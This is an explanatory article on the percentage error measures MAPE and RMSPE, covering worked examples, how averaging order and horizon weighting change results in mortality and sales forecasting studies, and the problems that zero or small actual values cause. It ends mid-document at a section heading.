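# Percentage error measures for point forecasts: MAPE and RMSPE across horizons and subgroups

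## What is a percentage error, and why is it used to judge forecasts?

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and root mean squared percentage error (RMSPE) summarise how far a set of forecasts was from the actual values. Both express each error as a percentage of the actual value and then average the percentages. MAPE is among the most common accuracy measures in business, where one company may forecast thousands of products that sell in very different quantities. RMSPE is less common and gives extra weight to large errors.

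MAPE and RMSPE both apply to point forecasts, which are predictions of a future value as a single number rather than a range or a set of probabilities.

### The parts of a forecast

Suppose that on 31 December a publisher forecasts the monthly sales of two books, a popular novel and a specialist atlas, for January, February and March. The forecast origin is 31 December, the last date whose data the publisher may use. The horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast, so January has h = 1 and March has h = 3. Each book is a subgroup, one of several series or populations forecast side by side. Subgroups can also be countries or age groups.

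When the quarter is over, the publisher can compare each forecast f with the actual value y. The forecast error is y − f.

| Book | Month (horizon) | Actual y | Forecast f | Error y − f | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | January (1) | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Novel | February (2) | 1,250 | 1,300 | −50 | 4% |
| Novel | March (3) | 800 | 1,000 | −200 | 25% |
| Atlas | January (1) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
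| Atlas | February (2) | 20 | 25 | −5 | 25% |
| Atlas | March (3) | 16 | 12 | 4 | 25% |

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006), a forecast that is too high has a negative error. The textbook chapter *Error measures* uses the opposite convention, so a positive average error means that the forecasts were too high on average. MAPE and RMSPE are the same under either convention because they discard the sign. The sign of a bias figure depends on the convention, so readers have to check whether the forecast was subtracted from the actual value or the reverse.

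The publisher's forecasts all share one origin and differ in horizon, which shows how accuracy changes as the forecaster looks further ahead. A forecaster can instead fix the horizon at, say, one month and move the origin forward, making a new forecast at the end of every month. This gives many errors at the same horizon. Hyndman and Koehler distinguish these two designs.

### Errors in the units of the data

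The plainest summaries stay in the units of the series. Write e for an error and n for the number of errors. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the minus signs and averages, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

For the novel, the MAE is (100 + 50 + 200) / 3, or about 117 copies, and the RMSE is about 132 copies. The RMSE is larger because squaring gives more weight to the March miss of 200. The two would be equal only if every miss were the same size. For the atlas, the MAE is 3.7 copies and the RMSE is 3.9.

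Either measure works for comparing methods within one series, but a single figure for both books in practice describes only the novel. The six absolute errors add up to 361 copies, of which the atlas contributes 11, or 3%. After squaring, its share falls below 0.1%. A method that forecast the atlas perfectly and left the novel's forecasts unchanged would lower the RMSE over all six errors only from 93.58 to 93.54.

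Mixed units make this worse, because the influence of a series then depends on the unit used to record it. If the publisher counted the atlas's revenue in pennies and the novel's sales in copies, the atlas's errors could far outweigh the novel's. The statistician Chris Chatfield argued that restating one series in pounds instead of dollars should not change the overall comparison of methods. With MAE and RMSE, it can.

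The best-known demonstration comes from the M-competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series from firms, industries and whole nations. It scored them on held-out values, which were the last 6 of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly series. The series differed enormously in scale, and one of the published scores was the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE.

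Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recount how Arnold Zellner claimed in 1986 that the Bayesian method in the contest was the most accurate, because its RMSE was the lowest. Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking. The ranking therefore could not support Zellner's claim, though it did not show that the Bayesian method was poor either. In *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988), Fildes and the contest's organiser, Makridakis, likewise traced good scores on squared error to a small number of series and to the effects of scale.

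In a commentary printed with Armstrong and Collopy's reply to their critics, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992), Chatfield called squared error perfectly reasonable for a single series. But Chatfield warned that averaging the raw figures across series could be "disastrous", and said readers should disregard the M-competition's results on that measure.

### Dividing by the actual

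A percentage error deals with scale by dividing each error by the value that occurred: 100 × (y − f) / y. Without its sign it becomes the absolute percentage error (APE), the last column of the table above. For a single series, the two measures are:

MAPE = 100 × (|e₁|/y₁ + |e₂|/y₂ + … + |eₙ|/yₙ) / n

RMSPE = 100 × √(((e₁/y₁)² + (e₂/y₂)² + … + (eₙ/yₙ)²) / n)

These are the MAE and the RMSE again, with percentage errors in place of errors. (Some authors use the letters RMSPE for root mean squared *prediction* error, which is a different quantity. Here the P always stands for percentage.)

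The novel has a MAPE of (10 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 13% and an RMSPE of 15.7%. The atlas has a MAPE of 23.3% and an RMSPE of 23.5%, which are almost equal because its three percentage errors are nearly the same size. The novel's forecasts were about thirty times worse than the atlas's by MAE, but clearly better by MAPE. Both rankings are valid. A warehouse manager with limited shelf space may care about copies, whereas someone who wants to know which book is harder to forecast will look at the percentages.

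Dividing each error by the actual value removes the units, since copies divided by copies leave a plain number. Multiplying every actual and every forecast in a series by the same constant therefore does not change its MAPE, which is the property Chatfield asked for. A manager can also understand a MAPE without knowing the product's sales volume. For example, the forecasts for the novel missed by an average of 13% of actual sales.

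The value of that readability is debatable. Armstrong and Collopy point out that percentages have no obvious implications for a decision. The cost of a bad inventory forecast depends on the money tied up in extra stock or lost in missed sales, and a 25% miss on the atlas costs far less than a 25% miss on the novel. Armstrong and Collopy rated the MAPE only "fair" on its relationship to decisions and the RMSE "good", even though they judged the RMSE unfit for comparing methods across series.

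Practitioners do not always read the figure correctly. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, surveyed 200 manufacturers and found an average MAPE of around 40% for individual items, both one month and three months ahead. Some answers were so high that they suspected the firms had reported their accuracy instead of their error, which makes the 40% average a doubtful benchmark for other firms.

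Even a correct MAPE of 13% is hard to judge by itself. It is usually compared with the MAPE of a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value or, for seasonal data, the value from the same season last year. Many papers call the first version the random walk forecast. (The M-competition used a different seasonal variant, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back.) If the novel sold 950 copies in December, the naive forecast is 950 for each of the next three months, and its MAPE is 15.9%. If the atlas sold 12, the naive MAPE is 28.3%. The publisher beat the naive forecast on both books, but not by much. SAS's *More on forecasting benchmarks* (2012) says that if a company's forecasting process does consistently worse than a random walk, something is terribly wrong with the process.

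### What the division presupposes

An error expressed as a percentage of the actual value makes sense only if zero on the scale means "none". This is true of sales, costs and populations, but *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) gives temperature as an exception. If the forecast is 12°C and the actual temperature is 10°C, the error is 20%. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast is 53.6° and the actual temperature is 50°, so the error is 7.2%. The percentages differ because the two scales put zero at different temperatures.

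The actuals must also be positive. With a negative actual, the formula above gives a negative "absolute" error. Taking the absolute value of the denominator as well removes the minus sign, but a company's result that swings between profit and loss is still not a sensible base for a percentage. Hyndman and Koehler use the monthly returns on Disney's shares as an example of an ordinary series with negative values. Those returns also include exact zeros, for which the percentage error is undefined.

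### Who uses percentage errors

Makridakis and colleagues reported five summary measures for the M-competition and listed MAPE first. The others were mean squared error, the average rank of each method, the median of the absolute percentage errors, and the share of cases in which one method beat another. Hyndman and Koehler, who advise against MAPE, later described it as the competition's primary measure and wrote that most textbooks recommend it.

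*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) collects four surveys of the measures that businesses and other organisations use: Carbone and Armstrong (1982), Mentzer and Kahn (1995), McCarthy and colleagues (2006), and Fildes and Goodwin (2007).

| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and Armstrong, 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| Mentzer and Kahn, 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
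| McCarthy and colleagues, 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| Fildes and Goodwin, 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

Part of the rise from 9% to 52% may reflect a real change in practice, but the first row does not measure quite the same thing as the rest. According to Armstrong and Collopy, the 1982 survey asked 145 forecasting experts which measure they *preferred* for drawing general conclusions about methods. It is safer to conclude only that about half of the organisations surveyed used absolute percentage errors by the mid-1990s, and that the share was slightly lower a decade later.

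Academics used percentage errors less often than businesses did. Gneiting also reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and counted the papers that summarised forecast performance with an average score. In the two forecasting journals, 13 of 57 such papers used the absolute percentage error and 44 used squared error. In the four meteorological journals, 2 of 109 used the percentage error. Gneiting guesses that businesses differ because they mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which cannot fall below zero.

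Practice in population forecasting is closer to that in business. Dennis Ahlburg, in another commentary printed with Armstrong and Collopy's reply, made a rough check of seventeen papers in the field. Ten used MAPE, four RMSE and three RMSPE, and none justified its choice. In the same exchange, Stephen Taylor observed that finance researchers usually take logarithms of prices and then compute the RMSE, which gives much the same result as RMSPE.

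Newer evidence on practice is more limited. In a 2012 survey by the consultancy Demand Planning, as reported by SAS, 67% of respondents used MAPE or a weighted version of it. An undated Demand Planning newsletter gives a figure of 52% for the volume-weighted version alone. If both figures describe the same survey, most of those respondents used a ratio of total error to total demand rather than the plain MAPE defined above. *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice*, by Fildes and Petropoulos, reports a later survey of 47 practitioners, almost three in four of whom considered measuring accuracy an important or very important problem.

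Researchers have also used MAPE to compare whole companies. *Forecasting Software in Practice*, a survey of 240 US corporations, ranked users of commercial packages, users of spreadsheets and those with no software by their MAPE. An average error in units sold would not have allowed this comparison. *Point Forecast Evaluation* (2024) still describes MAPE as commonly used, though it suggests alternatives. Qu (2026), in *Beyond Forecast Accuracy*, grants that MAPE has value but warns that the same figure can mean very different things in different businesses.

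Percentage errors put the novel and the atlas on one scale, but they leave open how to average over several horizons and subgroups, and whether a small group should count as much as a large one. It is also unsettled what to do when an actual value is zero or tiny, which forecasts MAPE and RMSPE favour, and whether the proposed replacements do better. Two further questions are how often the choice of measure changes which method ranks first, and how much a reader can conclude from a published MAPE or RMSPE.

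## How are MAPE and RMSPE averaged over horizons and subgroups?

The publisher's two books produced six percentage errors. A study of death rates can produce hundreds of thousands, one for each combination of country, sex, age, forecast origin and horizon. To reduce these to a single MAPE or RMSPE, the author has to choose which errors to average together, in what order and with what weights. The order often doesn't affect MAPE, but it does affect RMSPE, and the weights can affect both.

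### A mortality study, step by step

Shang and Haberman (2020), in *Retiree Mortality Forecasting*, compared two ways to forecast death rates at retirement ages, which insurers need to price annuities. One fits a model to people of all ages and keeps only the forecasts for the old, and the other fits a model to the old alone. Shang and Haberman tested both on data from 19 countries, with women and men separate, which makes 38 subgroups. Each series begins in 1950 and ends between 2011 and 2016.

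For a country whose data end in 2016, the test runs as follows:

1. Set aside the last 30 years, 1987 to 2016.
2. Fit the model to 1950–1986 and forecast every held-out year. This gives one forecast at each horizon from 1 to 30 years.
3. Add 1987 to the fitting data, refit the model and forecast the remaining 29 years, at horizons 1 to 29.
4. Carry on one year at a time until the origin is 2015, with only 2016 still to forecast.

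Forecasters call this an expanding window because the fitting data grow at every step. It yields 31 − h forecasts at horizon h, from 30 forecasts one year ahead to a single forecast 30 years ahead. Each forecast is a set of 41 death rates, one for each year of age from 60 to 99 and one for everyone aged 100 or over.

The two scores at horizon h are:

MAPEₕ = 100 × (sum of |y − f| / y) / (p × (31 − h))

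RMSPEₕ = 100 × √( (sum of ((y − f) / y)²) / (p × (31 − h)) )

Here y is the actual death rate at one age in one year, f is the forecast of it, and p is the number of ages. The sums run over all ages and all 31 − h forecast years. For a given country and sex, each formula averages 41 × 30 = 1,230 percentage errors at h = 1 but only 41 at h = 30, all from the same calendar year.

The 100 in the RMSPE must be outside the square root. A later manuscript of the same paper, Shang and Haberman (2021), appears to print it inside, which would multiply the result by 10 instead of 100. The tabulated values rule that out. One of the models is a version of the Lee–Carter model, a standard method that reduces the movement of death rates at all ages to one index and extrapolates it. Its one-year-ahead forecasts for Australian women have a MAPE of 4.45 and an RMSPE of 5.84. With the 100 inside the root,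 the RMSPE would be 0.58, which is impossible because an RMSPE cannot be smaller than the MAPE of the same errors.

Shang and Haberman pool the errors over ages and years within each country to compute a score for that country, then average the 19 scores with equal weight.

### The order of averaging

To see why that switch matters, suppose Group A has actual values of 1,000 and 1,100 at horizons 1 and 2, and forecasts of 980 and 1,045. Group B has actual values of 10 and 5 at the same horizons, and forecasts of 12 and 8.

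| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | MAPE of the row | RMSPE of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, absolute percentage error | 2% | 5% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Group B, absolute percentage error | 20% | 60% | 40% | 44.7% |
| MAPE of the column | 11% | 32.5% | 21.75% | |
| RMSPE of the column | 14.2% | 42.6% | | 31.7% |

The pooled MAPE is (2 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 4 = 21.75%. Averaging the two group MAPEs gives (3.5 + 40) / 2, which is also 21.75%, and so does averaging the two horizon MAPEs. Each of the four errors ends up divided by four whichever way the author goes about it. (Group B supplies almost all of the total despite its tiny volumes, a problem that gets a section of its own below.)

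RMSPE behaves differently because a square root is taken between the two rounds of averaging, so the same four forecasts have three different but legitimate summaries. The pooled RMSPE is √((4 + 25 + 400 + 3,600) / 4) = 31.7%, the mean of the two group RMSPEs is 24.3%, and the mean of the two horizon RMSPEs is 28.4%.

The averaged figures are lower for a general reason. In a balanced table, where every group has the same number of errors,

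(pooled RMSPE)² = (mean of the group RMSPEs)² + variance of the group RMSPEs.

A variance cannot be negative, so the mean of the group scores never exceeds the pooled score, and the two are equal only if every group has the same RMSPE. The groups in the example have scores far apart, at 3.8% and 44.7%, so their mean falls furthest below the pooled score. The horizon scores are closer together, at 14.2% and 42.6%, so their mean falls less far below it. A reader who has only the group scores can still recover the pooled RMSPE by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

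In Shang and Haberman's mortality forecasts for men one year ahead, the most accurate model was the Plat model fitted only to retirement ages. Its RMSPE ranged from 3.26% for the United States to 15.23% for Ireland, with a mean of 7.13% over the 19 countries. The same model fitted to all ages had a mean of 7.28%. Pooling the country scores instead raises the two figures to 7.74% and 7.77%. The version fitted to retirement ages is still more accurate, but its lead shrinks from 0.15 percentage points to 0.03, because pooling gives more weight to Ireland and New Zealand, where restricting the ages did not help.

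Software also fixes whether the root is taken before or after averaging. The documentation of *mean_squared_percentage_error*, a function in the Python time series library sktime, includes an example with two series whose mean squared percentage errors are 0.340 and 0.676. The root of their average is 0.713, but the function returns 0.703, the average of their roots. Pooling the errors in a spreadsheet will therefore give a different answer from calling the function, though neither calculation is wrong.

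In *Automobile demand forecasting*, Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025) forecast a German car maker's orders up to six months ahead, in 4,386 series at the most detailed level. They report averaging errors over the horizon within each series and then across series, following the M5 competition, a contest in forecasting retail sales. Their main score is a scaled error, which has a different divisor from RMSPE but also contains a root. Because they take the root within each series, one car variant with terrible forecasts raises the overall score by less than it would under pooling.

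The order of averaging doesn't change the overall MAPE when every group has the same number of forecasts at each horizon. Suppose group B had no forecast at horizon 2, which leaves errors of 2% and 5% for group A and 20% for group B. The pooled MAPE is 9%, the average of the group MAPEs is 11.75%, and the average of the horizon MAPEs is 8%. Missing data, series of different lengths and expanding windows all create this kind of imbalance.

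### What the gap between MAPE and RMSPE measures

MAPE and RMSPE summarise the same absolute percentage errors, and an exact identity connects them. Write a for one absolute percentage error and M for the MAPE, which is the mean of all the a's. The variance of the a's is the mean of (a − M)². Multiplying out the square gives

mean of a² − 2M × (mean of a) + M² = mean of a² − M².

The mean of a² is the RMSPE squared. Therefore

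RMSPE² = MAPE² + variance of the absolute percentage errors.

In the example, 1,007 = 473 + 534. The standard deviation of the four errors is √534, or 23.1 percentage points, which is larger than their mean. (The variance here divides by the number of errors, n, and not by n − 1.)

If every forecast misses by the same percentage, RMSPE equals MAPE. At the other extreme, if only one of n forecasts has any error, RMSPE is √n times MAPE. If the percentage errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the ratio of RMSPE to MAPE is about 1.25. A ratio well above that suggests that a minority of forecasts had much larger percentage errors than the rest.

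Two one-year-ahead results from Shang and Haberman show how much variation in the absolute percentage errors can raise RMSPE above MAPE. For Japanese women, one Lee–Carter variant fitted to all ages had a MAPE of 23.1% and an RMSPE of 25.0%. The implied standard deviation is 9.7 points, much smaller than the mean, so this model must have missed by a wide margin at most ages and in most years. For Irish men, the Plat model fitted to retirement ages had a much lower MAPE, 9.7%, but an RMSPE of 15.2%. The implied standard deviation is 11.7 points, larger than the mean, so most of these forecasts were probably decent and some were very poor.

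The gap between MAPE and RMSPE does not show where the poor forecasts are. They could be at one age, in one year or wherever the actual value was small, and finding them requires the individual errors. The identity also requires both measures to be computed from the same pooled set of errors. Applying it to the mean of the two group RMSPEs, 24.3%, and the MAPE of 21.75% would give a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points, less than half the true value.

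### How much each horizon counts

The expanding window produces 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 forecasts per country and sex, most of them at short horizons. To get one figure for all horizons, an author can pool the 465 forecasts, which gives the shortest horizon 30 times the weight of the longest, or compute a score at each horizon and average the 30 scores equally.

| | Share of an equal average over horizons | Share of a pooled average |
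|---|---|---|
| The 30 one-year-ahead forecasts together | 1/30 (3.3%) | 30/465 (6.5%) |
| The single 30-year-ahead forecast | 1/30 (3.3%) | 1/465 (0.2%) |
| Horizons 1 to 10 | 33.3% | 54.8% |
| Horizons 21 to 30 | 33.3% | 11.8% |

If MAPE rose by one percentage point per year of horizon, from 1% to 30%, the equal average would be 15.5% and the pooled average 10.7%.

Equal weighting is common in mortality research. *Dynamic principal component regression for forecasting functional time series* (2019) used the same 30-horizon window on Japanese death rates and defined its overall score as the mean of the 30 horizon scores. Each horizon score is a root mean squared error in the units of the data, so the root again comes before the average over horizons.

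When horizons are weighted equally, a very small share of the forecasts can move the result. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) averaged a score for prediction intervals equally over 19 horizons. At the longest horizon, each country had only two held-out years to score. For women, under one of the four model variants, that horizon's score was 2,824, while the average over all horizons was 1,036. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts therefore contributed 14% of the total. An interval score is not a percentage error, but equal weighting works the same way for both.

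Pooling is steadier, but it mainly describes short-range accuracy. The better choice depends on the use. An insurer selling 30-year contracts has little interest in an average that gives the 30-year forecast a weight of 0.2%, though it should also worry about relying on one forecast per country. A third option is to choose the weights deliberately, which sktime allows.

Percentage errors can also change with the horizon because the actual value in the denominator changes. If a series falls from 100 to 50 and the forecast is always 5 too high, the absolute percentage error doubles from 5% to 10%, although the error in the units of the data stays the same.

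With an expanding window, the one-year-ahead forecasts cover all 30 held-out years, but the 30-year-ahead forecast covers only the last of them. Where death rates are falling, the longest horizons therefore have the smallest denominators, which inflates their percentage errors. The Plat model's MAPE for men rose from 5.0% one year ahead to 52.8% at 30 years. Even a halving of death rates would only have doubled the MAPE, so most of the rise must come from larger forecast errors.

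One remedy is to score every horizon on the same target years. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (Li, Zhou and Pitt, 2026) does this with American death rates. For each target year from 2015 to 2019, it averages the absolute percentage errors over the 71 ages from 20 to 90, and then it averages the five yearly figures. Each year has the same number of ages, so the order of averaging cannot affect the MAPE. The denominators are also the same at every horizon, so they cannot explain a difference between horizons. However, the longer-range forecasts start from earlier origins, so their models are fitted to fewer years of data.

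*Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025) keeps the origins fixed instead. It uses ten, at the end of each month from March to December 2018, and forecasts the next 52 weeks from each for 30 countries and four age groups. Every horizon again has the same number of forecasts, but the seasons are not covered evenly. The first month ahead is never February or March, so the shortest-range score leaves out part of the northern winter, when deaths are high.

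### What one figure for all horizons hides

Li and colleagues report MAPE by horizon, and the scores for two of their methods show why this is useful. The first method uses annual death rates and monthly death counts jointly to forecast the annual rate directly. The second fits a Lee–Carter model to monthly data and adds up the monthly forecasts into an annual rate. The table gives the scores for forecasts made at the end of February, counting that calendar year as year 1. The last column is the simple average of the five yearly scores.

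| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, direct annual forecast | 5.13% | 5.81% | 6.70% | 7.80% | 8.21% | 6.73% |
| Monthly Lee–Carter model | 5.43% | 6.42% | 6.94% | 7.29% | 7.59% | 6.73% |

On the average alone, the two methods tie. In fact the joint model is better for the first three years and worse for the last two, and nobody choosing between them for a particular purpose should be indifferent. (A third method, which adds up monthly forecasts from the joint model, averages 6.12% and would be the sensible choice for most horizons.)

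The reversal in Shang and Haberman is larger. The Plat model fitted to retirement ages had the lowest average MAPE for both sexes one year ahead, but for neither sex 30 years ahead.

| Sex and model | MAPE, 1 year ahead | MAPE, 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Women, Plat model, retirement ages | 4.78% | 27.74% |
| Women, Lee–Carter model with Poisson errors, retirement ages | 5.12% | 19.37% |
| Men, Plat model, retirement ages | 4.97% | 52.76% |
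| Men, age-period-cohort model, all ages | 7.14% | 36.99% |

The age-period-cohort model allows for differences between generations as well as between ages and years. For men, it looks like a poor choice on the short-range figures but is the best on the long-range ones, though I trust the long-range figures less.

Each of the 19 countries contributes a single 30-year forecast, and all of these forecasts start between 1981 and 1986, so they cover roughly the same historical period. A table by horizon is most useful when it also gives the number of forecasts in each row.

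The same horizon label can cover very different forecasting tasks. When Li and colleagues add up monthly forecasts from the joint model, the MAPE for year 1 is 5.17% at the end of February and 2.34% at the end of October. Both count as "one year ahead", but by the end of October ten months of deaths are already known. The MAPE for year 2 barely changes, from 5.96% to 6.05%.

### What a report has to state

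The first thing to establish is what RMSPE stands for, because some authors use it for the root mean squared *prediction* error, which is the RMSE. The size of the number doesn't show which one an author means, because the two can be close. In the two-group example, the root mean squared percentage error is 31.7% and the root mean squared prediction error is 29.3 units. Printing the formula removes the doubt, as does using a different name. *Dynamic principal component regression*, for example, calls its measure the root mean squared forecast error.

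Authors also need to say whether they report percentages or fractions. sktime returns 0.49 for an error of 49%. The gradient-boosting study stops fitting its model once the largest in-sample "MAPE" drops below 0.001, which means 0.1%. This quantity is the largest single percentage error rather than a mean.

A MAPE computed on logged rates cannot be compared with one computed on the rates themselves. *Mortality Modeling and Forecasting with the Actuaries Climate Index* (2025) computes MAPE on the logarithms of death rates. If the actual rate is 0.010 and the forecast is 0.011, the ordinary error is 10%, but the error in the logarithm is only 2.1%. If the same rates are written as 10 and 11 deaths per thousand, the error in the logarithm becomes 4.1%, so the logged version loses the independence from units that was the reason for using percentages.

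Readers also need to know the forecast origins, the horizons and the number of forecasts at each horizon. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, reports all of these. It uses an expanding window and a test period from September 2020 to April 2026, with 57 forecasts at each of one, three and six months ahead and 45 at twelve months. With these counts, readers can calculate that the twelve-month forecasts would make up 21% of a pooled average and 25% of an average that weights the horizons equally.

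The author has to report the order of averaging and the weights. One sentence can cover most of this: "MAPE in per cent, on death rates at ages 60 to 100 and over, for one-year-ahead forecasts from 30 yearly origins, pooled within each country and then averaged over 19 countries with equal weight." For RMSPE, the author should also state when they took the square root. For both measures, they should report how many errors they left out because the actual value was zero.

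## What goes wrong when actual values are zero or small?

Suppose the publisher forecasts eight copies of the atlas for April and one sells. The forecast is seven copies too high, a far smaller miss than any of the novel's, but the absolute percentage error is 700%. Including April raises the atlas's MAPE from 23.3% to 192.5% and its RMSPE from 23.5% to 351%. If no copies sell in April, the month has no usable percentage error.

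| Actual | Forecast | Absolute percentage error | Effect on MAPE and RMSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8/0, infinite | Both are infinite, however good the other forecasts |
| 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined | Neither has a value until someone adopts a convention |
| 1 | 8 | 700% | Both are finite, but one month dominates them |

An infinite score cannot rank methods. A forecast of 8 and a forecast of 8,000 for the empty month both give an infinite MAPE.

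When the actual value and the forecast are both zero, the percentage error is 0/0, which is undefined even though the forecast was perfect. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, set 0/0 to 1 by convention, so this forecast counts as a 100% error. Software that replaces the zero denominator with a tiny positive number counts it as a 0% error.

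Small actuals are easier to overlook than zeros because the percentage error is still finite. The data science site Kaggle ran a contest to forecast daily sales at Rossmann stores and scored it by RMSPE. In *kaggle forecasting*, an entrant named mabrek reported that RMSPE typically ranged from 8% to 25% across models and stores. Mabrek then gave the example of a model that forecasts sales of 1,000 on a day when an overlooked holiday cuts them to 10, which is an error of 9,900%. If the model missed by exactly 10% on 999 other days, that one day would raise its MAPE from 10% to 19.9% and its RMSPE from 10% to 313%.

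Low values can also inflate the average without any such accident. On hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) found an MAE of 14.6 bicycles and a MAPE of 16.6%. An error of 14 bicycles is 1.4% in an hour with 1,000 rentals and 140% in an hour with 10. The two averages don't show how much of the 16.6% came from hours with few rentals, but the study found that percentage errors rose steeply as demand approached zero.

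Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, examined 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products of a consumer goods manufacturer. Zero sales were rare, but absolute percentage errors often exceeded 100%. Many of the extreme percentages arose only because sales were low, and the forecast errors behind them were not necessarily costly.

### A series that is mostly zeros

Zeros are normal in an intermittent series. One of the three examples in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* is 36 months of sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. Hyndman and Koehler held out the last 12 months for testing, and sales were zero in eight of them.

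Any method that forecasts a positive number in even one of the eight months with no sales has infinite MAPE and RMSPE. A method that correctly forecasts zero in all eight has an undefined MAPE. The median absolute percentage error is also infinite for a method that always forecasts some sales, because eight of its 12 errors are infinite.

Hyndman and Koehler also tried measures that divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same month. These fail whenever the naive forecast is exactly right, as happens when one month with a value of zero follows another. Their tables show undefined values for both the median and the geometric mean of these ratios. Of the measures they compared, only MASE, which divides by the naive forecast's average error on past data, was usable for all three series. They stress that these series are not unusual.

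This can matter even when a series has few zeros. If monthly sales follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts) with a mean of 3, only 5% of months have no sales, but a test period of 12 independent months has a 46% chance of including at least one.

### When the expected error is infinite

Even if actual values are never exactly zero, values close to zero can be common enough to keep the average percentage error from converging as the sample grows. For a fixed forecast f and a very small actual y, the absolute percentage error is close to 100 × f/y. Its expected value is therefore finite only if 1/Y has a finite mean, where Y is the actual treated as a random variable. The squared percentage error behaves like 1/y², so RMSPE requires the stricter condition that 1/Y² has a finite mean.

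De Myttenaere and colleagues proved that, for any forecast other than zero, the expected MAPE is finite only if the actual value y has no chance of being exactly zero and the chance of a value near zero shrinks fast enough. To check the second condition, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into slices, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on. In slice j, 1/y is roughly j, so the slice adds about j times its probability to the expected value of 1/y.

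Suppose the chance of an actual below ε is ε, as when all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The contributions are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the chance is ε² instead, the contributions shrink roughly like 2/j² and their sum is finite, so MAPE has a finite expected value. RMSPE still does not, because its contributions are j² times the probability, or roughly 2/j, and their sum grows without limit.

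The gamma distribution, a common model for positive and skewed quantities, covers both examples. Its shape, k, controls how often values near zero occur, since the chance of a value below a small ε is roughly proportional to εᵏ. If the mean is m, then

mean of 1/Y = k / ((k − 1) × m), if k is above 1

mean of 1/Y² = k² / ((k − 1) × (k − 2) × m²), if k is above 2

and both are infinite otherwise. The table gives the long-run scores of a forecaster who knows the true mean and forecasts it every time.

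| Shape k | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | MAPE | RMSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Infinite | Infinite |
| 2 | 71% | 127% | Infinite |
| 3 | 58% | 75% | 158% |
| 4 | 50% | 57% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 29% | 41% |

Expected RMSPE depends on how close the values come to zero relative to their mean, not on the mean itself. A series that averages a million can therefore have an infinite expected RMSPE, while one that averages 5 can have a modest one.

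Every test has finitely many forecasts, so positive actual values never produce an infinite score. But with a shape of 1, the MAPE tends to rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of forecasts. Two forecasters with the same skill can get very different scores depending on the smallest actual value in their samples. Davydenko and Fildes warn that even where the expected value is finite, the distribution is so skewed that it can take a very large sample for the average to come close to that value.

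The gamma model suits continuous quantities such as rainfall or power output. When sales are counted in whole units, any positive value is at least 1, so only exact zeros can make the expected percentage error infinite.

A forecast of zero has an absolute percentage error of exactly 100% for any positive actual value. If the mean of 1/Y is infinite, every other forecast has an infinite expected error, so zero is the best forecast under MAPE even for a product that sells every month. This is the extreme form of a general bias towards low forecasts, which the next section covers.

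### Tests of equal accuracy

One method will nearly always have a lower MAPE than another, so researchers often test whether the difference could be due to chance, usually with the Diebold–Mariano test. For each period, the researcher subtracts one method's loss (its squared, absolute or percentage error, for example) from the other's. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its estimated standard error. If the two methods are equally accurate, this statistic should follow a standard normal distribution in large samples.

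Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, points out that the Diebold-Mariano test relies on the central limit theorem, which is guaranteed to apply if the loss has a finite mean and variance. Franses disputes Diebold and Mariano's claim that the test works for any loss function, because squared and absolute errors meet these conditions but percentage errors do not.

Franses checked this by simulation. Each run generated 2,000 observations, used the first 1,000 to estimate two competing models, and then made 1,000 one-step-ahead forecasts with each, re-estimating as new data arrived. Across 10,000 runs, the test statistic closely followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors. For absolute percentage errors, its distribution was far from normal and differed between the two data-generating processes, so a researcher could not simply replace the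 normal table with another one.

The simulation is a hard case for percentage errors because its actuals are often close to zero and are negative half the time. They have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 7. MAPE is unsuitable for such data. For a series that stays well above zero, 1/Y is bounded and the moments exist, so Franses's objection does not apply to all percentage errors.

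If the actual values Y follow a gamma distribution, a test on absolute percentage errors requires a shape parameter above 2, because the errors have finite variance only if 1/Y² has a finite mean. A test on squared percentage errors requires a shape parameter above 4, because it needs 1/Y⁴ to have a finite mean. So for some series, the MAPE has a finite expected value but the usual test of a difference in MAPE is not justified.

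### What the usual patches do

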